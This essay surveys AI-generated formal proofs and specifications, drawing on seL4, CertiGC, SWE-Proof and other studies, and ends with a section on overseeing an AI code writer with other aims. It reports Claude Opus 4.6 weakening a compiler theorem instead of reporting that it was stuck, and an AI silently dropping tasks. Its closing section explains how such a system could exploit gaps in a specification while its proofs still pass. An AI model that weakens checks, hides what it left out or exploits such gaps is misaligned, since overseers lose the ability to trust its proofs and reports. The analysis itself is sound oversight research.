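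This safeguard caught a weakened theorem in a compiler proof. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on a property of programs that run forever and weakened the theorem instead of reporting the problem. The change came to light during the proof of the top-level theorem. No later proof will expose a weakened top-level theorem, so that statement most needs protection.

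### Upkeep of the seL4 proofs

Before AI systems could repair proofs, people had to do it, and seL4 provides the longest record of what that cost. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, couldn't give a general figure, but they describe several changes:

| Change | Time to build | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
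| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The last two changes were made before the team finished the original proof in July 2009. Adding reply capabilities (single-use permissions to answer a message) affected less than 5 percent of the code. But the kernel creates and deletes them as it runs, which broke properties that the proof relied on throughout. So the number of proved properties a change breaks can matter much more than the number of lines it adds.

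A change to the specification took the most effort of the later seL4 changes for which Klein and colleagues give figures. To prove that seL4 keeps secrets, the team had to remove places where the specification allowed more than one behaviour, because which behaviour the code followed could reveal a secret. Changing the specification and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months.

Updating seL4's proofs along with its code became routine. According to a January 2015 message on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel and verification teams choose the next features together, verify them on a separate branch, and then merge the code and the proof. Another message on the list describes the updates as "significant work" but sustainable, partly because the team picks changes that suit seL4's design. Some experimental features had been waiting for a while because they weren't ready for verification.

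The proof therefore affects which changes people make. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey by Talia Ringer and co-authors, quotes a review that calls the verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel." The burden also grows with the number of verified configurations, such as those for different processors. Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* points out that any change to the kernel's code requires new proofs for each one. By 2023, the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023).

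Other projects struggled to keep up with code changes. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that the Verisoft XT project at first copied every change in the production code into the version it was verifying, which took time away from verification. The alternative was to work on a fixed copy and adapt all the proofs at once at the end.

### What AI proof repair can absorb

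AI has made the mechanical part of this work much easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof is about the compiled kernel, so even a small edit to the source code moves addresses that appear throughout the proof. They updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases with surviving records, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts.

The longest update took 12.2 hours, almost a third of the total for all 25. The specification had to change because the source code had gained a check, although most of the kernel's addresses had also moved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project. One change could affect many files, and they often found the next problem only after another attempt, which took about an hour. Agents were also better at writing new specifications than at revising old ones.

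Many broken proofs need only a tiny repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested proofs after changes to how a program is organised. Changing one name in the proof fixed 109 of the 139 failures that suited a simple predefined repair.

A changed requirement can call for new ideas as well as new proof steps. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It sorts objects by age and often examines only the young ones. The original proof assumed that old objects never point to young ones, which was true as long as programs couldn't modify objects after creating them. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a new requirement that the collector support modification. An old object could then point to a young one, and if the collector missed that pointer, it could free memory that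 was still in use.

OpenAI's Codex proposed a replacement invariant that allows such pointers as long as the program has recorded them in a list that the collector reads. Wang judged this the right condition. Keeping the old assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would have excluded the programs that the new feature was for. After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found the old assumption still in the specification of the C code. Rocq had not flagged it because the assumption did not make the proof invalid.

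### When the environment changes

Tests can reveal that a model has stopped matching the world, which a proof checker can't detect. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small programs, ran them on an emulator and, where possible, on two RISC-V processors, and checked whether their model could produce the same results. They found 35 discrepancies. In the model, for instance, a disk handled requests in the order it received them, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. After correcting the model, they also had to update the disk driver's invariant and proofs.

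Once people know what has changed, agents can do much of the repair. Three updates to the standard processor model took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time. The longest included a fix for a bug that the xv6 proof had exposed in the model.

People can overlook an assumption even when it is written down. At one stage, the theorem that xv6's files survive a power failure assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made the theorem vacuous. An agent had noted the assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only near the end, when they asked whether all the projects were complete.

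Sometimes people want to remove an assumption that the original specification relied on. In 2011 the seL4 team considered it infeasible to prove that the kernel leaks nothing through timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains that a later attempt needed to track which memory addresses each operation touches. Adding this tracking to the existing specification would have made many read-only steps change state and disturbed proofs throughout the kernel, so the researchers built a separate extension first.

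### Keeping specifications current automatically

Some systems try to maintain the specifications as well as the proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow that studies a codebase, writes specifications for it and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems, and it found bugs in a drone autopilot.

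The danger with any such system is that the specification drifts to match the code. Suppose a programmer accidentally exempts foreign payments from the daily limit. A tool that updates specifications by reading the code might write:

```
C1:  paid  if and only if  own  or  foreign  or  s + a ≤ L
```

The proof then succeeds and the mistake becomes part of the specification. With the approved C1, the proof would have failed and somebody would have investigated. The autopilot bugs suggest that Lean Squad's specifications did more than restate the code. But with so little human involvement, those specifications can reflect only the intent that the owners expressed in the codebase's names, comments and documentation.

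*Event-B Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs a formal model and its proofs together. This is useful while people are still working out a design, because the error may be in the model. Verification can show that the proofs hold for the repaired model, but the repair may have removed something people wanted.

To prevent drift, a tool can propose changes to an approved specification but leave the decision to a person. For example, it would report that the code now exempts foreign payments and ask whether the bank intended this. Automatic comparisons, like the nightly tests of Cedar's code against its Lean model, can reveal a mismatch but not which of the two is right. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), scripts stop the agent that writes the proofs from editing the system's specification, and a second AI agent has to approve the work. The second agent starts without the first agent's conversation,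 so it is less likely to inherit its assumptions, but it has no more information about what the owners intended.

### How often intent changes

None of these studies measured how often specifications change in ordinary products, or what share of code changes alter what the software is meant to do. Kernels and compilers are a poor guide because existing programs depend on their behaviour staying the same. Verified software also needs fewer bug fixes, which are a common kind of code change. Klein and colleagues report that seL4 no longer needed fixes for implementation bugs.

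Requests to programmers often don't reveal whether the specification has to change. Lahiri gives the examples "add caching", "fix this bug" and "handle the empty-input edge case". Caching doesn't change the specification unless the stored answers can be out of date. A bug fix doesn't change it if the specification already ruled out the bug. Handling empty input requires a new specification if the old precondition excluded such input. Lahiri considers formalising these requests an open problem, because a tool has to work out both what should change and what should stay the same.

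The missing figure makes a large difference to the human workload. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month, and each change of intent takes half an hour to review. The team needs five hours a month to review specifications if 5 percent of the changes alter the intent, and 60 hours if 60 percent do.

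## Does specification become the limit on human oversight?

Sixty hours a month is more than a third of one person's working time, and a proof checker can't take over any of it. Several researchers therefore expect specification to limit how much AI-written software people can oversee. Their argument has three premises:

1. Code and proofs become so cheap that they no longer hold up a project.
2. Specifications still need human judgement.
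3. Human judgement doesn't scale. It grows with the number of qualified people and their working hours, while AI output grows much faster.

If all three hold, people can oversee only as much AI work as they can specify.

Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for Runtime Verification in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to specifications, but is less worried because writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann suspects the limit will be cultural, since people will take time to realise formal methods have become practical. The relative ease of writing specifications is a good reason to expect more verification, but once AI systems write the proofs, specifications may be most of the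 remaining human work.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that verification, testing and specification have always been the bottleneck, not implementation. De Moura is still hopeful, arguing that good engineers know what they want to build but lack the resources to prove it correct, so making proofs easier to produce would speed up every field where correctness matters.

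### Agents that receive a correct specification

The first premise holds up well when someone has already stated precisely what to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The human chose the next step and explained the reasoning when the agent got stuck, but wrote none of the proof.

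*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fail for lack of a correct specification, using 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. One bug report was about a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. The formal specification for the fix requires the plot's computed bounds to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of the 500 issues unaided and 95.1 percent when it received a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than unaided. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

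But people hadn't written the correct specifications either. An AI agent wrote them after seeing the project's actual fix, the faulty code and the hidden tests. Other AI systems then searched for counterexamples. So the models could write a good specification once they had detailed evidence of what the maintainers wanted. This supports a narrower version of the second premise, that people have to supply the intent but not necessarily the formulas. (Some of the ten-point gain may also come from what the specifications revealed about the hidden tests, although Ma and colleagues screened them for hints about the fix.)

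People also still catch errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 reference problems for specification drafting. Of the 14 specification errors found, human review alone caught nine, proof attempts alone caught two, and both caught three. In the nine cases, a valid proof already existed, but it proved the wrong statement.

### Do people know what they want?

De Moura's optimism depends on engineers knowing what they want to build, but Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes clients who don't know. Some offer a two-slide presentation as the specification of a giant system, and others a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois finds that the system doesn't match the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that somebody changed the system six months ago. When Galois asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients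 typically answer that they haven't thought about that situation.

Even a small component can require many such decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about the queue, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the program can run out of memory while adding one, and which operations must happen as a single step. *Specula* (2026) found that without expert guidance, AI agents have no reliable basis for choosing how much detail a model of a system should include.

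Galois argues that for most software no precise and coherent specification can be written. The most useful specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, users and designers agree on them, and they change little as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit specifications of this kind.

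The PDF document format has a well-maintained standard, but many PDF files break it. Users blame the reader program if a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. Galois spent several years formalising PDF for a DARPA programme. The resulting specification neither matched existing readers nor defined what they should do, and for most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad.

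Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and a clear job. A user interface is more like the seat, which depends on taste and on what users ask for, so there is no formula for a correct one. Keles still thinks people can prove particular properties of such software, and wants them to name those properties instead of calling the whole program "formally verified".

This distinction weakens Galois' conclusion. Nobody has to define the PDF format to prove that a PDF reader never writes outside its own memory. A complete specification may be impossible, so people can oversee part of a program's behaviour through specifications and have to judge the rest by using the program.

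### Specifications longer than the program

*The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits) describes a "specification inversion", in which a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The billing system from earlier might be an example if every discount and refund rule needs its own clause.

Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) makes a similar argument about plain-language specifications. OpenAI published one for Symphony, a tool that coordinates coding agents. The specification is a sixth as long as the accompanying code and contains database fields, formulas and blocks of code. Claude Code used it to write a Haskell version, which had several bugs and then made no progress on a simple test task. This was a single attempt, and a proof checker would have caught some of the bugs if the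 specification had been formal. Still, the example suggests that making a specification more precise makes it longer in any language.

De Moura replies that specifying a program is easier than writing an optimised version of it. A slow but obviously correct program, like ShardStore's reference models, can itself serve as the specification. For the search function, that could be a loop that reads the list from left to right. An AI system would then write the fast binary search and prove that the two programs always return the same result.

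The shortcut works when a program is complicated because it has to be fast, as with compression or encryption. It helps much less when the rules themselves are complicated. A billing program, for example, has to include every discount, however slowly it runs. De Moura and Livshits may therefore both be right about different kinds of software.

### How much faster could people have verified seL4?

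The records of seL4 make it possible to estimate how much work would be left if everything except specification became free. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, of which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, lists 7,500 as verified. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* breaks down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2.0 |
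| C code | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification, translated from the prototype | 0.2 |
| Proofs about seL4 | 11 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |

The total is 22.7 person-years, or about 272 person-months. If specification takes a share s of the work and everything else becomes k times faster, then:

```
speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)
```

The speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however large k becomes. The abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does without most of the implementation detail, took four person-months, so s is about 1.5 percent and the maximum speed-up is 68.

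If the Haskell prototype also counts as specification, human work comes to 28 person-months and the maximum speed-up falls to 9.7. The prototype settled in detail how the kernel would behave, and an AI system could have made only some of those choices without asking anyone.

The definition of specification matters less until AI makes the other work take almost no effort. If AI makes that work 10 times faster (k = 10), the overall speed-up is 8.8 if only the abstract specification counts and 5.2 if the prototype counts too. A new kernel would also benefit from the existing tools. The seL4 team estimated that repeating the project would take eight person-years. Relative to that baseline, the maximum speed-up is only 24 under the first definition and 3.4 under the second.

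The four person-months also leave out later corrections. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification, of which about half related to bugs and the rest made verification easier. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, report about 150 bugs in the specification, roughly as many as in the C code. If AI agents had done the proof, a person would still have had to decide on these changes. At two hours per change, that would have added 600 hours, or 3.75 months of full-time work, and lowered the maximum speed-up from 68 to 35.

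### What a reviewer can approve in a week

Once a specification exists, the limit is how fast people can approve it. Let v be the number of lines a person can read carefully in an hour, h the hours a week spent reading, and m the number of people who must read each line:

```
lines approved per reviewer per week = v·h / m
```

Suppose v = 100, h = 20 and m = 2. Each reviewer then accounts for 1,000 approved lines a week, so seL4's abstract specification, at about 4,900 lines, would take five reviewer-weeks.

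How much code this covers depends on how many lines of code each line of specification governs. Some systems described earlier differ enormously:

| System | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Code covered per reviewer-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Cedar's policy evaluator | 897 | 4,877 | 5,400 |
| UDP parser | 8 | 158 | 20,000 |
| ShardStore | 450 | 44,000 | 98,000 |

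These ratios are rough because the languages differ and AWS tests Cedar and ShardStore against their specifications instead of proving that the code meets them. But they vary so widely that the kind of specification matters more than reading speed. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks. Keeping up with that pace would take 33 reviewers at seL4's ratio but only one half-time reviewer at ShardStore's.

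The third premise is therefore right that people read slowly, but each line they approve can cover more code if specifications are reused or state general rules. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, one conservation rule and its proof carried over unchanged from one-time to scheduled payments, while the code, which nobody read line by line, grew substantially. However, the AI system sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections when a specification was longer than a few pages.

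AI can also speed up review. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that having AI review a specification before generating any code took about a sixth of the time of the project's other approach, and that the first program it generated was correct. This result comes from one simulation project, whose specification was partly in natural language. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also expects specifications to take less effort to produce, but describes this as a shift from writing them to checking that they match the intent. If drafting speeds up more than checking, unreviewed drafts will pile up.

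### When is it cheaper to read the code?

Engineers already struggle to review AI-written code. In interviews for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), one participant estimated that reviewing the code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change that spanned 189 files and argues that no reviewer can keep all the dependencies in mind at that size.

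For a program that people review only once, reading the specification is cheaper when:

```
S / v_S  <  C / v_C
```

Here S and C are the lengths of the specification and the code, and v_S and v_C are the speeds at which people read them. If people read code at 300 lines an hour and formal specifications at 100, the specification has to be less than a third as long as the code to take less time to read.

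By this measure, one careful reading of seL4's code would take 25 hours, compared with 49 for the abstract specification. But reading the code would provide much less assurance. Testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code before the team started verifying it in earnest, and verification found another 144. Reading the specification also takes less time overall if the code is revised repeatedly and its intent stays the same. For five such versions, reading all the code each time would take 125 hours, while reading the specification once would still take 49.

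Reading the code takes less effort than working from a specification when the program is a short script that will run only once, or when the specification would be about as long as the code. For a screen layout, looking at the screen is easier than reading the code or a specification.

### A code writer with other aims

Quality assurance is meant to catch mistakes, but oversight of a capable AI system also has to allow for a system that doesn't share the overseer's aims. A specification that is too weak may do little harm when an honest programmer writes the code. A system with other aims can look for the wrong result that best serves them while still meeting the specification, and write code that produces it. The proof will succeed, and the code may behave properly until it receives a particular input, in which case tests and past performance reveal little about the risk.

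seL4's security work provides a compact example. Suppose v1 is visible to an attacker and v2 is somebody else's secret:

```
Specification:   set v1 to 0 or 1
Code:            if v2 = 1 then set v1 to 0, otherwise set v1 to 1
```

The code meets the specification, but anyone who reads v1 learns the secret. A programmer with no interest in v2 would probably never write this code. The specification is enough to ensure that v1 holds a permitted value, but not to protect the secret. This is why the seL4 team had to remove open choices like this one from its specification, and even then the proof didn't cover timing leaks.

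A specification for oversight has to cover the program's result and also limit what the program may read, change and send, including through side effects that a specification for ordinary use would ignore. These limits make the specification longer, or at least harder to review.

Containment avoids some of that work. seL4's integrity theorem guarantees limits on which memory a program can change, whatever its code does, provided people have configured the system correctly. People can approve a theorem like this once and apply it to many programs they haven't specified. But a contained program can still do harm through the actions it is allowed to take. A payment program needs permission to send money, so somebody also has to specify who may receive it and how much.

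De Moura considers formal specifications the right defence against hostile code, such as code from a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned. Code review can't reliably detect deliberately hidden flaws. A specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI system that wrote the code. De Moura also wants the verifier to be independent of the company that supplies the AI. Both measures help only with behaviour that the specification covers.

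The second premise is also harder to avoid if an AI system may have different aims. A company concerned only with quality assurance could reasonably stop reviewing AI-drafted specifications once they contained fewer errors than those its own engineers write. But a low error rate isn't enough for oversight, because a system could leave one gap in a specification and exploit it later in the code. A second AI system could review the drafts, but people would need reason to believe it doesn't share the first one's aims or blind spots.

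People can't review everything, so they have to choose what to review. Lahiri suggests ranking specifications by how many bugs each would prevent. If the AI writing the code has aims other than its users', it makes more sense to rank them by how much damage a gap in each would allow. A bank would then review the rule about who may receive money before the rule for rounding interest, even if rounding errors are much more common.
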